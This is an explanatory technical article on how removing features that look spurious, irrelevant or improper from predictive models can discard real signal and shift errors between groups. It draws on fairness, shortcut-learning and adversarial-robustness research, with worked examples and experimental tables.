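# When removing seemingly irrelevant features discards real predictive signal

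## What makes a feature look irrelevant, and how features are removed

A predictive model uses a description of a case to estimate an outcome, called the target, such as whether a borrower will repay, whether a patient has a disease, or whether a photograph shows a cow. A feature is any property of the input that can affect the estimate, or any quantity the model computes from the input while producing the estimate. Developers often remove features because they look irrelevant to the target, unreliable, or improper to use, and the developers are often right. But a feature that looks wrong can still carry real information about the target, and removing it then makes the model's predictions worse, sometimes much worse for one group of people than for another.

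A feature can look irrelevant when it predicts the target but conflicts with what people expect. *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (Qu, Arguello and Wang, 2024) calls such features unintuitive. In classifiers trained to tell five-star Amazon reviews from one-star reviews, the word "problems" was a sign of five stars. A developer reading the list of influential words might well remove it as a mistake, but buyers write "no more problems" and "without any problems" about goods they like. In reviews of car parts, "fit" predicts a bad review because people mention fit when the part did not fit and rarely praise a part for fitting. The paper adds that a feature can also look odd because the training data were sparse and the model picked up an accidental pattern. A list of influential words does not show which features are accidental and which carry real signal.

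A common example is a classifier that separates photographs of cows from photographs of camels. The animal's shape is a core feature, one that people accept as a proper basis for the answer. But cows mostly stand on grass and camels on sand, so the colour of the ground also predicts the label in the training photographs. Most researchers would call ground colour a spurious feature, which loosely means that it correlates with the target in the training data but is not a proper or lasting basis for prediction. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, such as a new batch of photographs showing cows on beaches. If the model misclassifies those cows because it relies on ground colour, that feature is called a shortcut.

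Whether something is a shortcut depends on the model as well as the data. *UNMASK* (2026), a work on text classifiers, notes that many attributes may correlate with the label in training, but a given model may exploit only some of them. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) describes a direct way to check whether a robot that follows instructions in ordinary language has learned a shortcut. If instruction A always came with visual cue A in training, and instruction B with cue B, the test is to give the robot instruction A when cue B is present. The robot will follow the instruction if it has learned the task, or the cue if it has learned the shortcut.

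A proxy is a feature that stands in for another, as a postcode partly reveals race. Fairness through unawareness is the attempt to make a model fair by withholding protected characteristics, such as race or sex, from it. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) stress in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* that this omission is deliberate, unlike the common case where nobody recorded the characteristic. *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a course text from Stanford's MSE 125, calls the idea a folk theory ("don't let the model see race") and objects that a ZIP code may correlate with both race and the outcome.

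A model is calibrated if its predicted risks match observed frequencies, so that about 10% of the people it assigns a 10% risk go on to have the outcome. A model can be calibrated overall but not within groups. If it estimates a 10% risk for each of 100 men and 100 women, and 15 of the men and 5 of the women fall ill, it is calibrated for the 200 people together but underestimates the risk for men and overestimates it for women.

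### Three complaints behind "irrelevant"

Someone who calls a feature irrelevant may mean that it carries no information about the target, that its link to the target will not last, or that using it would be improper. Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for the others.

Whether a feature carries information in the data in hand can be tested on fresh examples from the same source. The usual measure is mutual information, written I(Y; S) for a target Y and a feature S, which is zero exactly when knowing S leaves the probabilities for Y unchanged. But testing features one at a time can miss useful ones. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) illustrates this with toy restaurant reviews of the form "the pizza was delicious". If "wasn't" appears equally often in good and bad reviews, it is uninformative on its own and I(Y; S) is zero, even though it reverses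 the meaning of the adjective that follows. A better measure is the conditional mutual information I(Y; S | C), which is how much S adds for someone who already knows the other features C.

New examples from the same source help little in judging whether a feature's link to the label will last, because whatever produced the link is present in them too. The strength of the link doesn't help much either, since mutual information alone cannot separate core features from spurious ones, as *FiLoRA* (2026) points out. The evidence has to come from different data, such as records from other hospitals or later years, or from understanding what produces the link.

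Causal knowledge is useful here, but a correlation can last without being causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and moonlight. Moonlight does not cause tides, but the phase of the moon affects both, so a model that predicted tides from the brightness of the night might do fairly well for as long as the moon orbits the Earth. They also observe that researchers who complain of poor generalisation rarely specify where the model should generalise to. Every correlation fails under some conceivable change, so the complaint means little unless they name the places, people or years in question.

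A feature can be informative and stable and still be improper to use. Online abusers do single out minority groups, so a comment that mentions such a group is more likely than average to be abusive. A filter that learns this will also flag harmless comments by and about members of the group. People also object to the use of characteristics that nobody can change, such as country of birth. However well these predict repayment, a lender who uses them leaves the applicant no way to earn a better decision. Accuracy figures cannot settle such objections, which depend on the law, the purpose of the decision, and who suffers from the errors. Accuracy is relevant only because removing a feature can reduce it, and the resulting errors may harm the people the removal was supposed to protect.

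Researchers often combine these complaints. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations and recorded all the reasons given in each for objecting to them. Failure to generalise appeared in 126 papers, irrelevance to the task in 104, harm in 80, and difference from human reasoning in 53. Only 12 used the causal definition that is standard in statistics.

Two of those grounds deserve some suspicion. Relevance often depends on how the developer framed the task. In one photograph from the image collection ImageNet, an angler holds up a tench, and only the fish counts as relevant because the permitted labels include "tench" but not "angler" or "person". The other ground, unlikeness to human reasoning, matches none of the three complaints. If a person would not have used a feature, that is a reason to investigate it, but it is weak evidence that the feature is uninformative,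 unstable or improper, particularly where developers hoped the model would outperform people.

### Two meanings of "spurious"

The technical literature does not use "spurious" in one sense either, and the difference matters for what removal should cost.

In what may be called the redundant sense, a spurious feature adds no information about the target once the core features are known. In Khani and Liang (2020), *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, the core features completely determine both the target and the spurious feature, so I(Y; S | C) = 0. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) adopts the same condition. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) also adopts it in the formal version of its definitions, with the warning that this version is incomplete because other confounding factors may be at work.

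A feature that is spurious in the unstable sense adds information in training but stops adding it in use, so I(Y; S | C) is above zero in training and zero in use. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) uses this definition for models that predict which search algorithm will do best on a given optimisation problem. Some of these algorithms use only the order of the scores they encounter. Stretching the scores unevenly while keeping their order doesn't change how such an algorithm behaves, but it changes many of the statistics that a model might use to describe the problem. Such a statistic can help prediction on the training problems and be useless on the stretched ones.

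The cows and camels show how the senses come apart. Suppose every photograph is sharp and the animal's shape always settles the label. Then the ground is redundant, however strongly it correlates with the label. Now suppose that a tenth of the photographs are too blurred for the shape to be clear. In those the ground does help, as long as cows keep to grass. Whether it is spurious in the unstable sense or a legitimate signal depends on where people will use the classifier and whether they may properly rely on the ground there. (A link that reverses in use, with cows on sand and camels on grass, falls outside the letter of the definition in Tanaka and colleagues, because the ground would still be informative. A model trained on the old link would fare worst of all.)

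Removing a redundant feature does not hurt an ideal predictor that knows the true probabilities, but Khani and Liang prove that it can raise the error of a model fitted to limited data. Removing an unstable feature should lower accuracy on data like the training data. An ideal predictor's log loss, a standard penalty based on the probability it gave to the actual outcome, rises by exactly the training value of I(Y; S | C). Removing a legitimate signal raises the loss in the same way, so we can't tell from a drop in accuracy on held-out data like the training data whether the removal was wise.

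*UNMASK* uses a looser definition, counting as a spurious correlation any pairing of a label with an attribute that shifts the label's probability in training. This would include both "problems" and "excellent". Eisenstein draws a contrast that is a useful corrective. If reviewers in a collection happen to like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" in "the pizza was amazing" predict praise. Changing "pizza" to "movie" leaves the review favourable, but changing "amazing" to "greasy" does not. A feature must correlate with the label to be spurious in this causal sense, but correlation is far from enough, and identifying spurious features also requires knowledge of the subject.

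There is no agreed definition of a shortcut. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) lists three in use: a feature that fails under distribution shift, a feature whose link to the label is not causal, and a non-robust feature, meaning one that a tiny, deliberately chosen change to the input can reverse. These definitions can conflict. Moonlight is a shortcut for predicting tides under the second definition because it does not cause them, but not under the first, because it would still predict them under any distribution shift likely to occur.

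Papers differ even on what counts as a "core" feature. *Salient ImageNet* treats limbs as a core feature of dogs because they are part of what a dog is. Li and colleagues require that two inputs share the value of a core feature exactly when they share a label. Limbs fail this test if the data also include cats, which have limbs but a different label.

### Four ways to remove a feature

The simplest method is to drop the column, so that the model never receives the feature. Fairness through unawareness usually works this way. Dropping a column can remove less information than the developer intended, because other columns may encode the same thing. For example, a browsing history contains many items that each correlate faintly with sex, and together they can reveal it accurately. Dropping a column can also remove more than intended if the feature is needed to interpret others, as when a blood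 test has different normal ranges in men and women. Calibration within groups can suffer for a related reason. When groups differ in risk, a model can generally match its estimates to each group's frequencies only if its input contains information about group membership.

A developer can instead change the training data, either by rebalancing the set of examples or by editing individual examples. Rebalancing means adding, dropping or reweighting examples until the target is equally common at every value of the feature. For instance, a developer could add harmless comments that mention a minority group until comments mentioning that group are no more likely to be abusive than others. Dropping examples wastes data, and any rebalancing that changes how common the target is overall will make the model's predicted risks inaccurate unless the developer recalibrates them.

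The toy reviews in Eisenstein show how much predictive signal can be lost. To make every individual word uninformative, a designer must make "was" and "wasn't" equally frequent in good reviews and in bad ones. "Delicious" then no longer predicts praise. The whole phrase still does, but a model that weighs words separately has nothing left to learn from. The designer also can't tell from the statistics that "pizza" should be balanced and "delicious" left alone.

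The other way to change the data is to edit it, for example by deleting identity terms from comments or cutting the background out of photographs. This also removes context, as when "no more problems" loses its last word and becomes "no more".

Many models first turn an input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and predict from that. Concept erasure alters the representation so that neither a person nor a later model can recover a chosen concept from it. The simplest version finds the direction in representation space along which the concept varies, then subtracts each representation's component in that direction. The method is attractive because a complete erasure also prevents later models from recovering the concept through proxies in the representation.

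Completely erasing a concept from a representation must damage every core feature that correlates with the concept. If the representation still held such a feature in full, a model could use it to guess the concept better than chance, and the erasure would have failed. Khani and Liang cite this corruption of core features as one of the known reasons why removal lowers accuracy. A weaker erasure, which only prevents linear models from predicting the concept, may spare more of the core features, but a more flexible model may then recover the concept.

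Ablation switches off an internal feature of a trained model, usually by setting it to zero or to its average value, and leaves everything else unchanged. The feature may be a single unit or a direction in the representation. One unit often contributes to several unrelated computations, so switching it off can disrupt all of them. Zero may also be a value the unit rarely took in training. In that case, later parts of the model receive unfamiliar inputs, and some of the resulting error comes from that disruption rather than from lost information. Setting the unit to its average reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. An ablated model also has no chance to adapt, whereas a model trained from the start without the feature may find substitutes for it. The two procedures can therefore give quite different estimates of how much the feature helps prediction.

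## Theory of when removing a feature raises error

A predictor that knows the true probabilities never gains from losing a feature, because it can ignore one that doesn't help. Kohavi and John (1997), in *Wrappers for feature subset selection*, state that adding features cannot lower the accuracy of the Bayes rule, which picks the most probable class given its inputs. This holds as long as the probabilities stay the same. Removing a feature can therefore improve accuracy only if the probabilities change once the model is in use, or if the model has to estimate them from limited data or cannot represent them properly.

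Limited data alone can make removing features worthwhile. Kohavi and John ran a standard decision-tree program on an artificial problem with three relevant and three irrelevant features. Five of the tree's 15 decision points tested irrelevant features, and its error rate was 24.3%, compared with 11.1% when the program used only the relevant features. But they also describe a feature that carries no information and is still needed. If a linear classifier must compare its weighted sum with zero, a feature that always equals one lets it shift that threshold. They consider such cases rare and generally recommend removing irrelevant features.

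Concept erasure can raise error by damaging core features. The four mechanisms below can raise error even when the developer removes the intended feature and nothing else.

### Noisy core features

Suppose a target y has mean 0 and variance 1, and a model receives two measurements of it. The first, z1, is y plus noise of variance 1. The second, z2, is y plus independent noise of variance 4. A developer might well drop z2 as a noisier copy of z1. The best prediction from z1 alone is 0.5 × z1, with a mean squared error of 0.500. The best prediction from both is 0.444 × z1 + 0.111 × z2, with an error of 0.444. Dropping z2 therefore raises the error by an eighth, and more training data cannot remove this increase.

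Guyon and Elisseeff (2003) make the same point about classification in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*. They take two classes centred at −1 and +1 on each of two measurements, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. Averaging the measurements shrinks the noise by a factor of √2, which cuts the error rate from 15.9% to 7.9%. Measurements that look redundant are truly redundant only if they are perfectly correlated.

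Now suppose z2 may lose its link to y once the predictor is in use, becoming independent of y and z1 with its variance unchanged. If that happens, the two-input predictor has an error of 0.568. Keeping z2 lowers the error by 0.056 if the link holds and raises it by 0.068 if the link breaks, so keeping it reduces average error as long as the chance of a break is below 45%. If the link might reverse instead of vanishing, the error after the change would be 0.691 and the threshold would fall to 22.5%.

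A developer can also keep z2 but give it less weight. At a 45% chance of a break, keeping z2 at its original weight and dropping it give the same average error. Refitting the predictor to allow for the risk roughly halves the weight on z2, to 0.057, and lowers the average error to 0.484, below that of either option. Unless a break is certain, giving z2 some weight yields a lower average error than giving it none, although the refitted predictor still does slightly worse than z1 alone if the break happens.

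*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* proves that relying on a feature raises a predictor's squared error if the feature adds nothing about the expected target in use once the core features are known. Under that condition, the error equals what it would be if the predictor's output were averaged over the feature, plus the variation in output that the feature causes. In the example after the break, these two parts are 0.506 and 0.062. But the condition is hard to meet. In that paper, the problem statistics that change when the scores are stretched don't meet it as a group, because they also carry information that stays valid. So the fact that a feature changes between settings is not enough to show that removing it will help.

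Unlabelled data from the new setting can sometimes show whether a link still holds. In the example, the covariance of z1 and z2 is 1 while both track y and 0 after the break, so a developer could detect the break without seeing any values of y. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) develops this idea for classifiers. A predictor that uses only stable features predicts labels in the new setting, and a second predictor learns from those predictions how the unstable features now relate to the label, with a correction for errors in the predictions. With enough unlabelled data, even stable features that do little better than chance can be enough for this method to work.

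The test case is a set of handwritten digits, coloured red or green, in which the digit's shape gives the right label 75% of the time. If colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in a new setting, following colour gives 90% accuracy. If it agrees only 10% of the time, reversing the colour-based prediction also gives 90%. A model that discards colour gets 75% in both settings. The method requires the stable and unstable features to be independent of each other once the label is known, which holds for z1 and z2 but often fails elsewhere.

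If the developer cannot learn which features will matter, it may be safer to keep them. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) analyses a linear model with two groups of features that both correlate strongly with the target in training. When it is uncertain which group the target depends on, keeping both minimises the worst-case error, provided the sample is large enough given the strength of the signal. This result applies only to features relevant to the object's broad class, and the same theorem is consistent with earlier work on the harm that other spurious features can do.

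The noisier the core features are, the more a predictor can gain from using other features. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) found in simulations that classifiers that model how each class produces its inputs used the spurious feature more as the core feature became less reliable.

The extra feature can help without measuring the target. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (Khani and Liang, 2019) shows that group membership can help even with infinite data and equal noise for everyone. In its example, two thirds of people belong to a group whose true values average 1, and one third to a group whose true values average 4. The model receives each person's true value plus noise of variance 1 and must estimate the true value. An extreme reading is probably extreme partly by chance, so the best single line for both groups pulls every estimate towards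 the overall average of 2. It overestimates the first group by 0.27 on average and underestimates the second by 0.55.

Given group membership, the model can pull each estimate towards the person's own group average instead. The average error in each group becomes zero, and the mean squared error falls from 0.727 to 0.400. (Race can correct for noisy medical records in the same way.) However, two people with identical readings get estimates 1.8 apart if they belong to different groups. The correction can also go out of date. If the groups later become alike, the gap in average error disappears at once for the model without group membership, but not for the model that uses it.

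### Features that work only in combination

A stair light with a switch at each end of the stairs is on when exactly one switch is up, a rule called exclusive-or. If each switch is up half the time, independently of the other, the position of either one has zero correlation and zero mutual information with the light, but the two positions together determine it completely. Removing one switch from the data cuts the accuracy of predicting the light from 100% to 50%, and a developer who screened features one at a time would have removed both.

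Exclusive-or is an extreme case, but milder ones are common. Guyon and Elisseeff construct a variable that is useless alone, because it has the same distribution in both classes, but that improves the separation when combined with a second variable. Similarly, if a shop scale shows the combined weight of fruit and crate, the crate's weight alone does not help predict the fruit's weight, but subtracting it from the reading gives the fruit's weight. The word "wasn't" had a similar role in Eisenstein's toy reviews.

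Removing features one at a time and retraining would show that both stair light switches matter, since accuracy drops when either is removed. But this test can fail when two features carry the same information. Kohavi and John describe a problem with five binary features in which the target is the exclusive-or of X1 and X2, while X4 is always the opposite of X2 and X5 the opposite of X3. Removing only X2 or only X4 doesn't reduce accuracy, because the model can use the other instead. A developer who therefore removed both would have a model that predicts no better than chance. Kohavi and John call X1 strongly relevant, because an ideal predictor loses accuracy without it. They call X2 and X4 weakly relevant, because each helps only when some other features are missing.

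The repair that uses unlabelled data also fails when features interact. If the label is the exclusive-or of a stable and an unstable feature, the stable feature alone does not predict the label, so labels guessed from it are useless.

Keeping a simple feature can also prevent a model from learning an interaction between other features. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, study a small neural network whose target is the exclusive-or of two inputs. A third input agrees with the label in most training examples. An ideal predictor would ignore it because the first two determine the label, but the network learns it first, and exponentially fast. Once the network classifies most examples confidently, little error remains to drive further learning, and the exclusive-or stays suppressed.

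As the number of inputs grows, the network's accuracy tends to 100% on examples where the third input agrees with the label and to 0% where it disagrees. A network trained without that input would have learned the exclusive-or from a similar amount of data, so removing the input would be the right choice in this case. The proof requires the share of disagreeing examples to shrink towards zero. When that share stays fixed, LaBonte and Muthukumar find preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the exclusive-or too, though it retains the shortcut.

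### Many weak features

A developer may also remove features because the evidence for each is too weak. Helmbold and Long (2012), in *On the Necessity of Irrelevant Variables*, show that such strict selection can greatly reduce accuracy. They simulated 100,000 binary variables, of which 99,000 were pure noise. Each of the other 1,000 matched either the label or its opposite with probability 0.6. Using 100 training examples, the learner kept every variable, or its opposite, that matched the label in at least a chosen share of the examples, and then took a majority vote of those it kept. The best votes were over 90% accurate, and the overwhelming majority of their variables were noise. Votes in which less than a quarter of the variables were noise were far less accurate.

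Rough calculations show how this can happen. If the learner requires 70 matches out of 100, only about 25 relevant variables pass, along with 8 noise variables that match by chance. Most of the list is relevant, but it is too short, and the vote is wrong about 19% of the time. At a threshold of 60, about 540 relevant variables and 5,600 noise variables pass. More than nine tenths of the list is now noise, but the error rate is only about 8%. At a threshold of 55, some 36,000 noise variables pass, and the error rate rises back to about 18%.

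Noise variables do little harm because their votes mostly cancel, while the small advantages of the relevant ones add up. Suppose n variables vote, k of them match the label with probability 1/2 + γ, and the rest match it half the time. The expected share of correct votes is 1/2 + γk/n. The majority is wrong only if the actual share falls short of this by at least γk/n. If the variables are independent once the label is known, a standard inequality for sums of independent quantities (Hoeffding's) limits the chance of that to

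exp(−2γ²k²/n).

The number of relevant variables enters as a square, but the total number does not. With γ = 0.1, a vote of 100 relevant variables and no noise has a bound of 13.5%. A vote of 1,000 relevant variables and 4,000 noise variables has a bound of 1.8%. (The actual error rates are about 2% and 0.2%.)

Helmbold and Long also prove that if, on average, at least a fraction λ of the variables in a method's model are relevant, then on some problems its error rate stays at or above about λ/4, while the error of the inclusive vote goes to zero. For example, a method that guarantees at least half its variables are relevant will err on at least about an eighth of cases in those problems.

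These results depend on the variables making independent errors. A block of identical noise variables would all vote the same way and could outvote the relevant ones. Helmbold and Long prove a weaker bound for variables that each depend on a few others, and they say that how much the effect matters depends on how closely real data resemble their model. They point to gene-expression data in which the best classifier used well over 1,000 genes but was trained on only a few dozen examples, though nobody can tell how many of those genes were irrelevant. The theory also assumes that weak links between features and the outcome persist when the model is used, so it gives no reason to keep a feature whose link is likely to break.

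### Too few examples to settle the weights

In their 2020 paper on removing spurious features, Khani and Liang rule out the explanations above by assuming that the core features are free of noise and the spurious feature is redundant. Removing the spurious feature can still raise the error when the model has more features than training examples. Many sets of weights then fit the training data perfectly, and the learner's inductive bias determines which one it chooses. Khani and Liang assume that it chooses the weights with the smallest sum of squares, as gradient descent, the usual training method, does in linear models.

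Their smallest example has two core features and one training example. The target is y = 2z1 + 2z2 and the spurious feature is s = z1 + αz2, for some number α. In the training example z1 = 1 and z2 = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. Without s, the smallest weights that fit are 2 on z1 and 0 on z2, with a sum of squares of 4. With s, weights of 1 on z1 and 1 on s also fit, with a sum of squares of 2.

The two models differ when z2 varies. Substituting z1 + αz2 for s makes the prediction of the model with s equal to 2z1 + αz2, so its effective weight on z2 is α. The true weight is 2, and the model without s uses 0. Removing s therefore raises the error when α is closer to 2 than 0 is, that is, when 0 < α < 4. At α = 2 the model with s is exactly right, even though z2 did not vary in training. At α = −1 it is worse than the model without s. We cannot tell from the single training example which case applies.

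The general result, Proposition 1, has the same structure. Let θ be the true weights of the core features in the target, and β their weights in the spurious feature. Split each into a part along the directions in which the training examples vary (θ₁ and β₁) and a part along the directions they never cover (θ₂ and β₂). The learner gives the spurious feature the weight

w = θ₁·β₁ / (1 + β₁·β₁).

Both models are exact in the directions covered by training. In the others, the model without s uses weights of zero, and the model with s in effect uses wβ₂. Let Σ be the matrix of average squares and products of the core features in the group of interest. The two errors are then

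without s: θ₂ᵀΣθ₂

with s: (θ₂ − wβ₂)ᵀΣ(θ₂ − wβ₂).

Removal raises the error exactly when w has the same sign as θ₂ᵀΣβ₂ and |w| is less than 2|θ₂ᵀΣβ₂| / (β₂ᵀΣβ₂). This means the target and the spurious feature must be related in roughly the same way in the unseen directions as in the seen ones. Because Σ differs between groups, removing the same feature can lower the error for one group and raise it for another.

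A second example, with three core features, shows such a split. The true weights are 2, 2 and 2, the spurious feature is s = z1 + 2z2 − 2z3, and the one training example again varies only in z1. The model with s acts as if the weights were 2, 2 and −2, so it is right about z2 and badly wrong about z3. The model without s uses 2, 0 and 0. Writing Σ22 and Σ33 for the average squares of z2 and z3 in a group, and Σ23 for the average of their product, removal lowers the error exactly when

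Σ22 + 2Σ23 < 3Σ33.

Removal thus helps groups that vary mainly in z3 and hurts groups that vary mainly in z2. The paper's prose mistakenly swaps these two groups, as does a companion article from Stanford AI Lab.

Removing a spurious feature can raise error even when the data are balanced. Khani and Liang prove that for almost any list of targets and spurious values, there are core features for which removal lowers the error on one test set and raises it on another, even though the training set and both test sets share that list. In their illustration, the target is y = z1 + z3 and the spurious feature is s = z1 + z2 − z3 − z4, where the z's are core features. The two training examples are (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), with targets 1 and 0. Since s equals 1 in both, it carries no information about the target, but the learner still gives it a weight of 1/3. On the test cases (0, 2, 1, 0)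 and (0, 2, 0, 1), where s is again 1 and the targets are again 1 and 0, the model with s predicts −1/3 both times. The model without s predicts 0 both times and does better. On the test cases (0, −2, 1, −4) and (0, 1, 0, 0), which have the same targets and values of s, the model with s is exactly right both times, while the model without s wrongly predicts 0 for the first.

Removing one spurious feature can also increase reliance on another. If two spurious features explain the same part of the training data, the learner spreads weight across both, so removing one shifts weight to the other. In one of the paper's examples, the weight on the remaining feature rises from 2/3 to 1.

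Khani and Liang tested these ideas outside linear regression with CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They trained a small neural network on 1,000 labelled photographs to detect whether a person was wearing lipstick. The spurious feature was a separate input indicating whether the person wore earrings. The table gives average accuracy over 50 runs, and its last column is for a remedy called robust self-training.

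| Group | Share of photographs | With earrings input | Without it | Without it, after self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |

Removing the earrings input lowered overall accuracy by one percentage point, but accuracy rose by about 26 points for people wearing only earrings and fell by about 11 for people wearing both. The model with the earrings input was also fragile, as its accuracy fell to 66.7% when an adversary could set that input to whichever value did more damage. In a further test, a model that used both hair colour and earrings got 37.0% of the earrings-only group right. Removing hair colour lowered this to 33.3%, which is consistent with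 the result on multiple spurious features.

The second experiment used Wikipedia comments containing any of 17 identity terms, with 500 labelled examples. Replacing the terms with a neutral marker lowered accuracy at detecting toxic comments from 90.1% to 89.0%. Accuracy changed most for comments containing "gay", falling by 40 points on the toxic ones and rising by 19 on the harmless ones. The gap between the terms with the highest and lowest accuracy fell from 70.1 points to 28.4 among toxic comments and from 20.5 to 1.8 among harmless ones.

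The 40-point fall is hard to interpret as purely a loss. The identity term carries real information, because some comments are toxic when they are about one group and not when they are about another. But the human raters were also biased; for example, they had labelled "username is gay" as toxic. A model that stops reproducing such labels has lower measured accuracy even though its predictions are no worse.

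Robust self-training is meant to keep the benefit of the spurious feature in a model that doesn't use it. The developer first trains a model with the feature, then uses it to label a large set of unlabelled examples. A second model, without the feature, is trained on both the original labels and the new ones. In the linear theory, with enough unlabelled examples, the second model makes exactly the same predictions as the first. In the two-feature example, it would put weights of 2 and α directly on z1 and z2, so it would also repeat the first model's mistakes whenever α lies outside the range from 0 to 4.

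In practice the copying was imperfect, which helped the smaller groups. On CelebA the remedy recovered 0.7 of the one percentage point lost and kept nearly all the gain for people wearing only earrings. This is the best evidence that the shortage of labelled data caused most of the overall drop, because the final model had no earrings input and so could not have used information available only there. For toxic comments the remedy recovered about half of the 1.1 points lost, and Khani and Liang attribute part of the remaining drop to the information and rater bias that the identity terms carry.

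Their third experiment supports the same explanation. They placed two handwritten digits side by side and had a model identify the left one, which matched the right one 90% of the time. Removing the label of the right digit lowered accuracy from 92.7% to 92.1% with 1,000 labelled examples, and the difference shrank as the training set grew.

The exact formulas hold only for linear regression without noise, where the spurious feature is a linear function of the core features and the learner picks the smallest weights. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* shows that reliance on a spurious feature also depends on how strongly training penalises large weights and on how the features vary together. In Khani and Liang's setting, the effect vanishes once the training examples cover every direction, because the models with and without the spurious feature then both recover the true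 weights. More varied training data can therefore fix this kind of drop in accuracy, but if the core features are noisy, they need to be measured better.

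## Image experiments on patterns that people ignore or cannot see

Experiments on photographs show that real models use features that people would dismiss as noise, including some that people cannot see.

Much of the evidence comes from work on adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a model misclassify them. For example, an attacker can make a model label a photograph of a dog as a cat through changes that people cannot see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that adversarial examples can exploit non-robust features, which predict the label on ordinary images. Earlier researchers had mostly treated such errors as defects in the model, caused by overfitting or by high-dimensional geometry.

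### Useful features that a tiny change can reverse

Their definitions concern a task with two classes, written y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f turns each image x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is useful if the average of y·f(x) is at least some ρ > 0. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even when an adversary makes the worst allowed change δ to every image, so that for some γ > 0

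average of [minimum over δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ.

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

When f is a weighted sum of pixel values, an adversary whose changes have length at most ε can lower y·f(x) by up to ε‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the list of weights. For both the changes and the weights, length is the square root of the sum of the squared values. Under the worst changes, the feature's usefulness falls from ρ to ρ − ε‖w‖, which is negative if the weights are large enough.

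An invented example shows how drastic this can be. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and each photograph consists of 3,072 values between 0 and 1. Suppose that every value is on average 0.005 above its usual level in one class and 0.005 below it in another, and that the values vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. Guessing which of the two classes a photograph belongs to from a single value is then right only 52% of the time, but guessing from the sum of all 3,072 is right 99.7% of the time. An adversary limited to changes of length 0.5, the limit Ilyas and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, can shift every value by 0.009. People wouldn't notice such a small shift, but it cuts the accuracy of guessing from the sum to about 1%.

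Ordinary training selects features only for how well they predict the label, so it doesn't penalize a model for relying on such a sum. Adversarial training does, because it replaces each training image with the altered version, within the allowed distance, that most increases the model's error.

Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained, or "robust", model to build a "robustified" training set from which they tried to remove non-robust features. For each original image, they took an unrelated training image and adjusted its pixels until the robust model's last internal representation of it closely matched that of the original. They gave the adjusted image the original's label. Because they picked the starting image without regard to that label, whatever remained of it should not help to predict the label. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary model.

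They then trained new models in the ordinary way on each set and tested them on CIFAR-10 test images, both unaltered and adversarially perturbed.

| Training images and method | Ordinary accuracy | Under attack, length 0.25 | Under attack, length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, ordinary training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Robustified, ordinary training | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
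| Control, ordinary training | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training data made an ordinarily trained model much harder to fool, so vulnerability depends partly on the data. Training on the robustified set also lowered ordinary accuracy by ten points, but most of that drop need not come from lost features, because training on the control set, which was meant to preserve everything an ordinary model uses, lowered accuracy by nearly eight.

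### Training on images that look mislabelled

The second experiment did the opposite and left only non-robust features pointing to the right answer. Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class for each training image, changed the image slightly so that an ordinary model assigned it to that class, and then labelled it with that class. A person would see, for example, an ordinary photograph of a dog labelled "cat".

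In one version, the researchers chose the target class at random. In the other, they used the next class on the list, so every image of a given class received the same wrong label. They trained new models on these sets and tested them on unaltered photographs with correct labels. Restricted ImageNet, the second collection in the table, groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones, such as dogs, birds and insects.

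| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, next-class labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. To classify real cats correctly, the new model must have learned from the altered dogs some pattern that real cats also have. If the tiny changes had exploited only quirks of the first model, learning them would not have helped the new model classify unaltered photographs.

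The next-class version is the stricter test because the visible content is misleading. A model that learned from it that dog shapes mean "cat" would misclassify real dogs as cats. Ilyas and colleagues therefore also scored the models against the shifted labels. The CIFAR-10 model agreed with the true labels 43.7% of the time and with the shifted ones 16.2%, so it had relied more on the invisible patterns than on the visible shapes.

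When they used a robust model to make the tiny changes, the result reversed. The new model's predictions matched the true labels only 5.8% of the time and the shifted labels 65.5% of the time. One would expect this if changes that small cannot alter the features a robust model uses. They also tested the original models on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set with a slight distribution shift. The next-class model scored 44% and the random-label model 55%, so the patterns were not specific to one heavily used test set.

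These results show that I(Y; S) is above zero when S is the non-robust features. The predictive signal lost by removing S depends on I(Y; S | C), where C is the robust features, and these results do not measure it.

### Features, bugs or both

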